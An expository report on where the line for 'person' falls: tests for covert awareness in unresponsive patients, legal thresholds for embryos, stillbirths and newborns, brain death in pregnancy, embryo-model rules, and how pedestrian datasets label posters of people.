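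The method that flagged 23% wrongly treated several measurements from the same command as statistically independent, which made small differences look more certain than they were. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the method flagged only 0.8% of the new patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. The method based on Claassen's code did fairly well, flagging 6.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second.

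These figures come from reconstructions, and a second reconstruction of two of the methods gave quite different results. They also don't show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive. But the false-positive rate greatly affects how to interpret a positive result. In the hospital example, where 38% of aware patients pass, a 5% false-positive rate would produce 3 wrong positives alongside 15 correct ones, and a 23% rate would produce 14 wrong ones.

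*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, reviewed 94 studies and found signs of covert consciousness in 33% of patients overall. Studies with stricter rules for a positive result found fewer cases, and those with more EEG sessions per patient found more.

### Small movements of the face

Some seemingly unresponsive patients move when asked, but too slightly for a doctor to notice. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, built SeeMe, a program that tracks individual pores on a patient's face in a video, with a resolution of about 0.2 mm. They recorded 37 patients with recent brain injuries who had arrived in a coma. The patients heard commands through headphones to open their eyes, stick out their tongue or smile, each repeated ten times. A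 video counted as positive if the face moved after at least three of the ten repetitions.

SeeMe detected eye movements after the command in 30 of the 36 patients with usable videos. Doctors saw eye-opening in 25 of them, and on average first saw it about four days later than SeeMe did. Five patients responded to SeeMe but never followed a command in an examination during the study, and three of them regained consciousness before leaving the hospital.

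A patient's face can move after a command because the voice startled them, so the team trained a second classifier to identify the command from the movement. It was right for 81% of the eye commands, 47% of the smile commands and 37% of the tongue commands, when random guessing would give 33%. Its overall accuracy was 65%, but 246 of the 423 usable videos were of the eye command. If the test data had the same mix, always guessing "open your eyes" would have scored 58%. The evidence that these patients understood the words is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they moved.

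### The missing ground truth

Researchers have no independent way to check how often a test for awareness is wrong. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, points out that people can only infer whether someone else is conscious, and that the clinical standard for this inference is behavior. Researchers developed the brain tests because behavior can mislead, so they can't use behavior to settle a disagreement between a brain test and a bedside examination.

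Tests for hidden awareness can be partly checked. Healthy volunteers are certainly aware, so testing them shows whether a method can detect awareness at all, but their brains are not injured. Recordings made without commands show how often a method finds a response when there was nothing to respond to, but not how often it misreads an unaware patient's automatic reaction to a voice. Recovery suggests that a patient was aware earlier, but an unaware patient may recover later and an aware one may never recover. A few patients can report afterwards what they experienced, though those who die or never regain speech can't. McDonough describes a man who vividly remembered conversations from a time when nobody realized he was conscious.

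Without a ground truth, researchers can't say how many unresponsive patients are aware, even with good data. Suppose that aware patients in Bodien and colleagues' study passed the tests 38% of the time, whether or not they could respond at the bedside. If the tests wrongly flagged 5% of unaware patients, the 60 positive results among 241 patients would mean that about 60% of all the patients were aware. If the tests wrongly flagged 20%, the same results would mean that about 27% were aware.

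Part of the uncertainty is also about definitions. Someone could accept that a patient's brain distinguishes "move" from "relax" and still doubt that this amounts to the kind of awareness that matters morally. Others would reply that keeping an instruction in mind for minutes and repeatedly acting on it is stronger evidence of a mind than many accepted bedside signs, such as following an object with the eyes.

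For people who tie personhood to awareness, a positive test for awareness may establish that the patient is a person, but it doesn't settle whether treatment should continue. One patient might want every chance to recover, while another might find being aware but unable to speak or move worse than being unaware. Researchers have asked a few patients yes-or-no questions by having them imagine playing tennis for "yes" and being in their house for "no", but McDonough reports that this has rarely worked.

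### What chatbots told relatives

Many relatives now ask chatbots their questions. Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions*, wrote 57 questions like those families ask, such as whether a CT scan can show if a patient is conscious. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each question once in English and once in Italian. Two specialists graded the 228 answers against current evidence and good practice, and a third decided the 29 cases where they disagreed.

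| Model and language | Correct and complete | Correct but incomplete | Partly correct, with significant errors | Incorrect and potentially misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 45 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| o1, English | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, Italian | 37 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| o1, Italian | 45 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

GPT-4o scored 93% in English and 81% in Italian, and o1 scored 96% and 84%, with incomplete answers counted as correct. GPT-4o expressed sympathy much more often than o1. Both answers graded as incorrect came from GPT-4o and were about whether a test could reveal consciousness. In one, the model wrote that an EEG can show whether a brain is minimally responsive or completely unresponsive, which greatly overstates how decisive the test is.

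The specialists wrote the questions without involving families. They asked each question only once, so the study doesn't show how much the answers vary. Both models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so current models probably have lower error rates.

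## Embryo, fetus and newborn

The hospital robot also passed a pregnant woman, and its rule did not specify whether her fetus was a person. Few countries use one answer for every purpose. A country may set one threshold for counting deaths, another for murder and another for laboratory research, so the same fetus can be a victim in a criminal court but not appear in the national statistics. The 1981 presidential commission wanted a single legal standard for death, but lawmakers have mostly accepted several standards for the start of life.

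### From fertilization to viability

At fertilization, a sperm and an egg form a single cell, the zygote. After five or six days, it has become a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst. At implantation, the blastocyst attaches to the lining of the womb and burrows into it. Biologists call the developing organism an embryo for roughly the first eight weeks after fertilization and a fetus from then until birth. Doctors usually count a pregnancy from the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilization, so an embryo "at six weeks" is about four weeks old.

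Viability is the ability to survive outside the womb with medical help. With intensive care, some babies born at 22 weeks survive, as do most born at 25. At a clinic without a ventilator, viability comes weeks later. Anyone who uses viability as a cut-off also has to decide what chance of survival is enough, and laws often leave that decision to the doctor.

### Live birth and stillbirth

The World Health Organization (WHO) defined live birth in 1950, and most countries still use its wording, which GFMER's *Live birth definition* reproduces. A birth is live if the baby has completely left the mother's body and then breathes or shows "any other evidence of life", such as a beating heart, a pulse in the umbilical cord or definite movement of voluntary muscles. The length of the pregnancy doesn't matter. A fetal death is a death before the baby has completely left the mother's body, shown by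 the absence of any evidence of life afterwards.

Under the United Nations definitions in a guide by the Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2022), a "death" can occur only after a live birth, so registrars record a fetal death as a separate kind of event.

A newborn whose heart beats for only one minute counts as a live birth, but a brain-dead adult is legally dead even if the heart keeps beating for months. The rules differ because registrars need a sign that any midwife can check, so that clinics everywhere count births the same way, while doctors who declare brain death are deciding whether a patient's life has ended.

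WHO's definition of fetal death has no lower limit, so countries choose when a loss becomes a stillbirth that must be registered. *3.2 million stillbirths* explains that the international disease classification ICD-10 counts stillbirths from 500 grams. If nobody weighed the baby, ICD-10 uses 22 weeks of gestation or a length of 25 centimetres. Smith (2019) lists national thresholds of 24 weeks in the United Kingdom, 26 weeks in Bulgaria and 180 days in Italy, while Germany and Poland use weight. According to The Journal, Ireland requires either 500 grams or 24 weeks.

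Suppose a baby is born at 22 weeks, weighs 480 grams, and has a heartbeat for two minutes. Most European countries would record a live birth because of the heartbeat, since they register live births at any stage of pregnancy.

| Stillbirth rule | Two-minute heartbeat | No sign of life |
|---|---|---|
| From 22 weeks | Live birth, then neonatal death | Stillbirth |
| From 24 weeks (United Kingdom) | Live birth, then neonatal death | Not registered |
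| From 180 days (Italy) | Live birth, then neonatal death | Not registered as a stillbirth |
| From 500 grams or 24 weeks (Ireland) | Live birth, then neonatal death | Late miscarriage |

With no heartbeat and another 20 grams of weight, the baby would have counted as a stillbirth in Ireland. Primary Care Notebook's *Anomalies in the definitions* describes a similar abrupt change in classification in Britain, where a baby born at 23 weeks who shows signs of life and then dies is counted as a neonatal death, but one who shows no signs of life isn't counted at all.

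Countries calculate national death rates from these records. In a hypothetical region, 10,000 births at 24 weeks or later include 30 stillbirths and 20 babies who die soon after birth. Ten more babies are born at 22 weeks, each with a brief heartbeat.

| How staff record the ten babies | Neonatal deaths per 1,000 live births | Stillbirths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| Live births, as WHO's definition requires | 3.0 | 3.0 |
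| Stillbirths | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Miscarriages | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A hospital that overlooked brief heartbeats would record a third fewer newborn deaths. UNICEF's *Stillbirth definition and data quality assessment* (2022) reports that staff commonly misclassify stillbirths as miscarriages or neonatal deaths, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to avoid blame or paperwork.

The threshold has a similar effect even when every record is accurate. Ireland had 65,913 births at 22 weeks or later in 2015, including 17 stillbirths before 24 weeks, 51 between 24 and 28 weeks, and 222 after that. Its stillbirth rate was therefore about 4.4 per 1,000 counting from 22 weeks, 4.1 from 24 weeks and 3.4 from 28 weeks, WHO's usual threshold for comparing countries. Ireland has also used two thresholds at once. A minister told the Oireachtas (1993), the Irish parliament, that the health department's birth statistics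 started at 500 grams and the national statistics office's at 28 weeks.

Reported stillbirth rates can differ even when sources use the same threshold. *Clarity and consistency in stillbirth reporting in Europe* (2022) compared two sources of data on the same 31 countries in the same year, counting only babies of at least 500 grams. The average stillbirth rate was 4.4 per 1,000 in the official European statistics and 3.5 in a research network's data.

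### The born-alive rule

English judges long ago drew a similar line for homicide. Under the common-law born-alive rule, an attacker who injured a fetus was guilty of homicide only if the child was born alive and then died of the injury. If the fetus died in the womb, the attacker might be guilty of a crime against the woman but not of killing a person. The rule existed partly because nobody could prove that a fetus had been alive before the blow. Modern scans have largely solved that problem, but the rule also makes clear what the law forbids.

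California's supreme court applied the born-alive rule in *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970). Robert Keeler had kneed his pregnant former wife in the abdomen, and doctors delivered a stillborn girl with a fractured skull. The court held that "human being" in the state's murder law meant someone born alive, and that judges could not widen a crime after the fact. Within months, the legislature extended the law to the killing of "a human being, or a fetus", with an exception for abortion. Because the new law listed fetuses separately, the legislature did not have to decide whether a fetus was a human being.

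The same question reached the European Court of Human Rights after a mistake at a French hospital. In 1991 a doctor in Lyon confused Thi-Nho Vo, who had come for a routine pregnancy check, with another patient named Vo who needed a contraceptive coil removed. He ruptured her amniotic sac, and the pregnancy, at 20 to 21 weeks, could not continue. France's highest criminal court refused to treat this as unintentional homicide because criminal laws must be read strictly. Vo argued that France had failed to protect the fetus under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects "everyone's right to life".

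In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation by 14 votes to 3. Because European countries had not agreed on when life begins, the court left the question to each country. It thought it neither desirable nor possible to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child was a person under the convention. Even if it was, the court considered Vo's ability to sue the hospital for damages enough protection. The decision resembles a classifier's abstention, although the court still ruled in France's favor.

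The United States Congress moved away from the born-alive rule in the Unborn Victims of Violence Act of 2004. The act, now in the US Code as *Protection of unborn children*, makes it a separate offence to injure or kill an "unborn child" while committing one of many listed federal crimes. The term covers "a member of the species homo sapiens, at any stage of development", if carried in the womb. An attacker can be guilty without knowing that the woman was pregnant. Intentionally killing the fetus carries the same punishment as killing a human being, except that the death penalty is not available. Prosecutors can't use the act against anyone for medical treatment or for an abortion the woman agreed to, or against the woman herself.

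Supporters of the law saw it as justice for two victims, while many abortion-rights groups feared that its definition would become a precedent for banning abortion. The exceptions show that lawmakers can call a fetus a victim of one act without forbidding another act that ends its life, though this doesn't settle whether the combination is morally consistent.

Two years earlier, US Congress' *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* (2002) had defined the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in every federal law to include any infant "born alive at any stage of development". Its signs of life are close to WHO's, but the list is closed and omits the catch-all "any other evidence of life". The 22-week baby with the two-minute heartbeat is therefore a person in federal law. A final clause keeps it from affirming or denying any legal status before birth, so a program would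 be wrong to infer from the act that a fetus is not a person.

### Viability and the American constitution

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn, and that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. States could ban abortion once the fetus was viable, except when the woman's life or health required an abortion. The justices placed viability at about 28 weeks, or perhaps 24. When the court reaffirmed the viability rule in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), it noted that better care for newborns had moved viability to 23 or 24 weeks.

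*Casey* defended viability as the point at which a second life could exist apart from the woman, and said that a woman who had not acted by then had in a sense accepted the state's intervention. Critics reply that a fetus's worth can't depend on how good the nearest hospital is. The majority in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) used this criticism when it overruled *Roe* and *Casey* and upheld Mississippi's ban after 15 weeks. The objection is strong against viability as a measure of moral status, and it also applies to "irreversible" as a test for death, since what can be reversed depends on the medical care available. It is weaker if viability is a compromise between the woman's claims and the state's. The *Dobbs* majority said its decision did not rest on any view of when prenatal life gains rights.

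State abortion bans now begin at different points in pregnancy. According to KFF Health News' *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia*, by mid-2025 nineteen states banned abortion at or before 19 weeks, and thirteen of those banned nearly all abortions. Georgia bans it once an ultrasound can detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks.

The viability limit can also return through a state's own constitution. Wyoming's supreme court struck down a near-total abortion ban in January 2026, leaving abortion legal there until viability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Justices Declare Near-Total Abortion Ban Invalid* (2026). The Wyoming Legislature (2026) then passed a law against ending the life of "a child with a detectable heartbeat". *Wyoming’s latest abortion ruling reignites lawmaker criticism of judicial branch* (Mullen, 2026) reports that the speaker of the state house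 complained of "an activist court" in June after a further ruling.

### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In 2020 a patient at an Alabama hospital wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic, picked up some frozen embryos, and dropped them because they were cold enough to burn. The couples who had created them by in vitro fertilization (IVF) sued under a state law, dating from 1872, that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a "minor child". Courts had already applied that law to fetuses in the womb.

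In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court let the claims proceed. Catholic News Agency's *After Alabama Supreme Court’s embryo personhood ruling, what comes next?* reports that the vote was 8 to 1 and that the court called the law "sweeping and unqualified". The judges saw no basis in the law for excluding children outside the womb. They also pointed out that, under the clinic's reading, a baby grown to full term in an artificial womb might not count as a child, because it would never have been inside a mother. The obvious reply is that lawmakers in 1872 did not have frozen embryos in mind, much as Yudkowsky's Greek labelers did not have patients on life support in mind.

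Several clinics stopped treatment because routine IVF often involves discarding embryos. Within three weeks the legislature passed a law that protects providers from lawsuits and prosecution when embryos are destroyed during treatment, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Creeping Personhood*. The law didn't address whether an embryo was a child, so in a classifier's terms, the legislators changed the action that followed from the label without changing the label itself.

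The change reassured clinics in Alabama more than it did patients elsewhere. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) describes Allison Mertzman and her wife, who lived in California and stored nine embryos in Michigan. In 2022 they had the clinic destroy the embryos because they worried about their liability if a shipment thawed in a state that treats embryos as persons. A rule meant to protect embryos therefore contributed to the destruction of these nine, although the couple feared what such laws might mean and knew of no case that anyone had brought.

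### Laws of 2025 and 2026

Puerto Rico changed its murder law in early 2026. Mercer County Outlook's *Puerto Rico to recognize unborn babies as human beings* (2026) quotes the new text, which defines "human being" to include the unborn at any stage of gestation in the womb, "for the purposes of this chapter". Drafters use such phrases to keep a definition from applying to other laws. In July 2026 Missouri's governor signed a law that, according to News From The States' *Missouri Gov. Kehoe signs controversial ‘born-alive’ abortion bill into law* (2026), lets prosecutors bring a first-degree murder charge against a health worker who knowingly kills a child born alive.

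Other proposals failed, including a Kentucky bill that would have applied the same homicide principles to a fetus as to anyone else (Northern Kentucky Tribune, *All abortion-related bills die in 2026 legislative session*, 2026). Opponents of abortion disagreed about whether to prosecute women, and no committee heard the bill.

Some legal definitions concern only money. Georgia lets parents claim an embryo or fetus as a dependent on state taxes. A Wisconsin law of April 2026 lets parents claim up to $2,000 for a stillbirth if the state requires a fetal death report, according to Pro-Life Wisconsin's *2025-2026 State Legislation*. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2026) argues that personhood wording lays the groundwork for banning abortion even when it appears in a tax law. In its *2025 State Policy Report* (2025), Americans United for Life welcomes laws that protect life "from conception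 to natural death". Both groups evidently expect definitions to spread beyond the purposes their drafters state.

Four American laws give quite different results for an embryo, a fetus and a newborn.

| Law | Frozen embryo | Fetus at ten weeks | 22-week newborn with a brief heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born-Alive Act, for the wording of federal laws | Not addressed | Not addressed | Person |
| Unborn Victims of Violence Act | Not covered | Unborn child | Covered only for an injury before birth |
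| Alabama's wrongful-death law | Child | Child | Child |
| Puerto Rico's murder law | Outside the new definition | Human being | Human being |

### Arguments about moral status

None of these laws shows which beings we ought to protect. People who think protection should begin at fertilization usually start from biology. They argue that a zygote is a living human organism, and that every human being has the same right to life, however small or dependent. Lila Rose of the anti-abortion group Live Action, quoted in the Human Life Review, praised the Alabama ruling in these terms. This view easily explains why newborns and severely disabled people have full rights, which is difficult to explain if rights depend on mental abilities.

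The main objection is that belonging to a species seems to be the wrong kind of fact to carry so much moral weight. If we met intelligent aliens, we would presumably protect them because they could think and suffer. A defender can answer that protection is owed to any creature of a kind that naturally develops reason, which would include the aliens. Critics also point to the number of embryos that die naturally. Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026) report in *Human stem cell-based embryo models* that only about a third of fertilized eggs develop beyond the third week. Hardly anyone treats this as a medical emergency on the scale of a plague. That is evidence of what people believe about embryos, but it doesn't show that they are right. Nor does the high death rate itself show that embryos aren't persons, since infants were persons even when they died in huge numbers.

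A related argument relies on potential. An embryo can't think yet, but it will if all goes well. The usual reply is that the potential for a status doesn't give anyone the rights that go with it. A crown prince, for example, will probably be king, but he can't yet command the army. Supporters of the argument say that an embryo directs its own development, while a prince only waits for an office.

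In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis tried to avoid the dispute over personhood by asking why it is wrong to kill an adult. He answered that it takes away everything the victim would have valued in later life. He argued that a fetus typically has such a future too, so killing it is usually wrong for the same reason. In the most serious objection, Jeff McMahan argues that an early fetus has no mind to connect it with that future, so it loses much less by dying than an adult would. Marquis's supporters respond that the fetus and the later adult are the same organism, so the future belongs to both.

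Others hold that a being can have interests only once it can feel. This would make early abortion much easier to justify than late abortion. Many scientists doubt that a fetus can feel pain before about 24 weeks, when the necessary connections to the cortex form, but a few think it might be possible from as early as 12. So even people who accept sentience as the criterion still have to settle when it begins. The main problem with the criterion is that pigs and dogs are at least as sentient as newborns, so anyone who wants newborns to have a stronger right to life than pigs needs a further reason.

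In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for argument's sake that a fetus is a person. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs their kidneys for nine months. He has a right to life, yet it seems they may disconnect him, because that right doesn't include the use of their bodies. Opponents reply that a woman who chose to have sex shares responsibility for the fetus's need, and that many abortions kill the fetus instead of merely ending support. The objection about responsibility doesn't apply to rape, and Thomson's defenders deny that accepting a risk of pregnancy means agreeing to continue one.

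Wyoming's court reasoned similarly in January 2026. According to the ABA Journal, its chief justice accepted that an abortion "ends the fetal life" but held that the decision is still one a woman makes about "her own health care". If bodily autonomy is decisive, labeling the fetus a person does not settle whether abortion is permissible.

The hospital robot can largely avoid this dispute because it could hardly injure the fetus without running into the woman, whom its rule already protects. A program that manages a fertility clinic's freezers can't avoid it, because the embryos it stores are outside a woman's body.

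### Brain death during pregnancy

Marlise Muñoz was 14 weeks pregnant when she collapsed in Texas in November 2013, and doctors later declared her brain-dead. Her family said she would not have wanted life support. The hospital refused to remove it, citing a state law. Good Morning America's *Judge Orders Pregnant Texas Woman Off Life Support* quotes the law as forbidding anyone to "withdraw or withhold life-sustaining treatment" from "a pregnant patient".

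In January 2014 Judge R. H. Wallace ruled that the law didn't apply because Muñoz was dead. He needed only the definition of death to decide the case, and he did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. Courthouse News reports that both sides had agreed the fetus was not viable, and the hospital disconnected the ventilator that weekend. The judge's reading is natural if the law exists to keep the pregnant patient alive, but her death is a weaker reason to stop the ventilator if the law exists to protect the fetus, which was still living.

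Adriana Smith, a nurse in Atlanta, was about eight weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain-dead in February 2025. Georgia's abortion law calls unborn children "a class of living, distinct persons". The Associated Press' *Baby delivered prematurely from brain-dead woman on life support in Georgia* (2025) reports that, according to her family, doctors at Emory University Hospital said the law did not allow them to take her off life support. Her mother said the family should have had a choice, but did not say they would have ended the pregnancy. Doctors delivered a boy weighing 1 pound 13 ounces in June and took Smith off life support days later. Live Action reports that he went home in February 2026, still on oxygen.

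Georgia's attorney general said the law had never required this, because removing life support is not an act "with the purpose to terminate a pregnancy". The state senator who wrote the law thought the hospital had acted appropriately. Both are Republicans who oppose abortion, and neither disputed that Smith was dead or that the law treated the fetus as a person. The attorney general's reading depended instead on how the law defined the forbidden act. KFF Health News used the word "died" for the moment Smith came off the ventilator in June, although doctors had declared her dead four months earlier.

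There is little evidence on such pregnancies. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cites a review of 35 published cases in which doctors supported a brain-dead woman's body, for about seven weeks on average. Twenty-seven babies (77%) were born alive. The share was 55% when brain death occurred between 14 and 20 weeks of pregnancy, 92% between 20 and 24 weeks, and 100% after that. Doctors may be more likely to publish successes, and Smith was much earlier in her pregnancy than the women in any of these groups. Her family could therefore have learned little from these figures about her son's chances.

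### The 14-day limit and embryo models

In many countries, researchers who study human embryos left over from IVF must stop growing them after 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that comes first. The streak is a groove that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, an embryo can usually no longer split into twins, which is one reason people treat the streak as the beginning of an individual. Martinez Arias and colleagues trace the limit to an American proposal of 1979 and a British committee led by Mary Warnock in 1984. Britain made the limit law in 1990.

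For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish that long. Now they can grow embryos to about day 14, and a committee of the Dutch Health Council has recommended allowing supervised research beyond that point. Supporters say studying the next week of development could explain many birth defects and miscarriages. Opponents can reply that a limit has little value if people move it as soon as it starts to prevent something. But if the limit was always a compromise between research and respect for the embryo, new benefits are a fair reason to reconsider it.

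Embryo models expose a gap in the definition of an embryo. Scientists make these structures from stem cells, including those made by reprogramming adult skin cells. A blastoid imitates a blastocyst. A gastruloid imitates parts of development from about day 14 to day 21, but it has no tissue for a placenta and can't become a complete embryo. Martinez Arias and colleagues define an embryo by its origin, as what follows the fertilization of an egg or an equivalent process such as cloning. By that definition, a model is not an embryo, however closely it resembles one. The 14-day limit doesn't help either, because a model has no day of fertilization to count from, and a gastruloid starts at roughly the stage where the limit would fall.

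The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) used to divide embryo models into "integrated" ones, which included the tissues that support an embryo, and simpler "non-integrated" ones, which needed less oversight. Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics* notes that some of the simpler models developed advanced structures. The ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction, and its rules now restrict what people do with a model without deciding what it is. Every three-dimensional model needs a scientific reason, a fixed endpoint and suitable oversight. Researchers must not put one into a human or animal uterus, or grow one in the laboratory to the point where it might be viable.

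Rules for embryo models still depend on knowing what counts as a model. *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* (Lewis and Holm, 2026) argues that the boundary remains unclear for constructs that copy only one stage or structure of an embryo, and that oversight could come late if a team spreads the work over several projects. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) describes Japan's 2026 guidelines, which treat current models as distinct from embryos. The guidelines allow fairly flexible research, ban reproductive use, and leave room for revision if later models become harder to distinguish from embryos.

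## Telling people from pictures of people

The life-size poster in the hospital corridor is far less disputed than the cases around death and birth. The difficulty is mostly factual, because a camera may record almost the same pattern from a man and from a good photograph of him. But researchers labeling images still have to decide what to call the poster, and they have made quite different choices.

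### How a detector finds a person

A person detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, compared four common designs on street scenes recorded from a car in 31 European cities. The most accurate, Faster R-CNN, works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network converts the pixels into a grid of numbers that describe local patterns. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to larger parts such as heads and legs.
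2. The first stage places boxes of many sizes over the grid and keeps those that probably contain an object.
3. The second stage scores each of these boxes as person or background and adjusts its edges.
4. Several boxes often surround the same person, so the program keeps the one with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this step can delete a second person who is partly hidden behind the first.

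Engineers train the network on images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. The training program takes its examples of "person" from those boxes and its examples of "background" from the rest of the image.

A life-size photograph has the outline, proportions and colors of a pedestrian, so the network can produce nearly the same numbers for both. The rule "has the shape of a person" fits almost every label in a set of street images as well as the rule "is a person" does. The two rules differ only on posters and other likenesses, much as the heartbeat rule and the brain rule differed only on the ventilator patient. An image often contains clues that a figure is a picture, such as a frame around it or feet that don't touch the ground, but the network won't learn to use them unless the training labels separate posters from people.

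Braun and colleagues found that clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things their best detector mistook for pedestrians. As they raised the score threshold, depictions and reflections made up a growing share of the remaining false positives, which suggests that the detector gave many of them high scores.

### What annotators do with a poster

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) asked annotators to search 5,000 street images for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark each one as an ignore region. During training, the program took no background examples from these regions, and during testing, a detection there did not count as a mistake. The dataset has 35,016 people and 13,172 ignore regions.

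Ignore regions also solve the problem of crowds too dense for annotators to separate into individuals and figures too small to identify. If engineers treat these areas as background, they teach the detector to reject real people. Zhang and colleagues reduced their detector's miss rate, the share of people it fails to find, from 12.7% to 11.4% on an older benchmark by leaving these areas out of training. Braun and colleagues saw a similar difference, 10.9% against 9.4%.

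That is a good reason to ignore a distant crowd but a much weaker one to ignore a poster, since a driver wants the detector to reject posters. A defender of ignore regions could reply that penalizing a detector for a lifelike poster might make it less reliable on real people with the same outline. A researcher who only wants to compare how well detectors find pedestrians may also not need to know how they handle posters.

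*WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) followed the same policy with 13,382 images from web searches, giving crowds a separate label and marking fake humans as ignore regions. It has 13,433 of these regions, about one per image, and 386,353 people. Likenesses of people are therefore not rare in ordinary photographs, although web searches may turn up more of them than a camera in a hospital corridor would.

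Braun and colleagues instead gave depictions and reflections their own class. They counted a detection on a poster as a false positive because of the intended use in vehicles, but noted that other researchers could easily ignore such detections. A separate class keeps more information than a general "ignore" label, which may not show what was in the region. A developer can treat the posters as background, learn them as a category, or leave them out.

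*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for animals. Its collection of rare objects in 423,798 driving images has separate classes for real cows, deer and horses and for statues of them. It also has seven classes of people, including police officers and people with sticks or crutches, but none for statues of people.

Art historians want the opposite result from car makers. For *Poses of People in Art*, Schneider and Vollmer (2023) had annotators draw boxes around every figure that looked human in 2,454 artworks, 10,749 figures in total. Dolls, sculptures and pictures within pictures all counted, as did reflections that were recognizable as human on their own. Annotators boxed the human part of a centaur and left out an angel's wings. They included severed heads, so David holding the head of Goliath counted as two figures. They left out severed arms, partly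 because an arm has fewer of the points that the researchers used to describe a pose.

In *SniffyArt*, Zinnen, Madhu and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test for 1,941 people in 441 artworks showing smell-related gestures. The head must be visible, along with at least two other body points that clearly belong to the same person, and the figure must stand out from the background. Goliath's head would apparently fail this test. Zinnen and colleagues admit that no guideline could completely prevent annotators from disagreeing about whether some figures stand out enough. They also report that detectors built for photographs do much worse on artworks, so a photographic poster is probably more likely than a painted mural to fool a car.

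| Dataset | Label for a pictured person | Use in training | A detection on the picture counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Ignore region | Left out | Neither right nor wrong |
| WiderPerson | Ignore region | Left out | Neither right nor wrong |
| EuroCity Persons | Depiction or reflection | The developer can choose | Wrong, unless the tester chooses to ignore it |
| Poses of People in Art | Human figure | Example of a figure | Right |

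Each choice suits its purpose, but reusing the labels for another purpose is risky. A detector trained on the art-history labels could score perfectly on a test that uses the same labels and still make the hospital robot stop at every portrait.

The street datasets also exclude some real people from scoring. When Zhang and colleagues score pedestrian detection on CityPersons, they disregard people who are sitting or in unusual postures, just as they disregard posters. Braun and colleagues do the same for people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass. A detector could therefore miss someone lying in the road without lowering its score. These rules make sense for measuring how well a program finds upright pedestrians, but the robot must also avoid running over a patient who has fallen in a hospital corridor.

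### How a score can hide the mistake

Suppose a street contains three pedestrians and one poster of a person. Detector A marks all four figures, and detector B marks only the pedestrians. As with the corridor photographs, the guideline affects precision. It also affects recall, the share of labeled people that a detector finds.

| Guideline for the poster | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
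|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Count it as background | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Count it as a person | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 3/4 |

If the tester ignores the poster, both detectors score perfectly, although a car using A might brake for an advertisement. B scores higher if the poster counts as background, and A scores higher if it counts as a person. Each detector's boxes are the same in all three cases, so the ranking depends entirely on the guideline.

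The first row is the easiest to misread. A buyer who sees 100% precision may assume that the detector never mistakes anything for a person, even though the tester has removed the objects most likely to cause that mistake. A separate count of detections on depictions would prevent this misreading, but testers can report one only if annotators have recorded which ignored regions contain depictions.

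### Mislabeled figures

Annotators don't always follow the guideline. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) examined 78 driving datasets and found errors in the EuroCity labels. Annotators had used "person-group-far-away" for some posters, reflections on car bodies, and passengers visible through bus windows. Huang and colleagues warn that such labels could mistrain a detector and reward it for finding people who aren't there.

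The warning about rewards may be too strong. The label appears to be the one Braun and colleagues used for ignore regions around distant groups. If so, their scoring rules don't reward a detection on a mislabeled poster, though they also don't penalize it as they should. Bus passengers are also an odd example of "fake" persons, because they are real people. They aren't pedestrians, though, and a car can't hit them without hitting the bus.

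In a more worrying example from the survey, some people on a zebra crossing had the far-away label, although they were closer to the car than others whom annotators had labeled as pedestrians. If the scoring program ignores that label, a detector can miss people directly in front of the car without any effect on its score. Huang and colleagues don't estimate how common these errors are.

Braun and colleagues measured how much bad labels can matter by deliberately spoiling their own training data.

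| Change to the training labels | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Add a false box at a random place for 20% of the people | 9.4% |
| Remove the boxes of 25% of the people | 11.7% |
| Label 11,000 lookalikes as pedestrians, equal to 10% of the real ones | 12.7% |

The lookalikes were things that a partly trained detector had mistaken for people. False labels on random patches of road or wall did no measurable harm, presumably because the patches had nothing in common for the network to learn. False labels on the lookalikes did more damage than removing a quarter of the real labels. Posters of people are also lookalikes, so labeling them carelessly could harm the detector even if they are a small part of the data.

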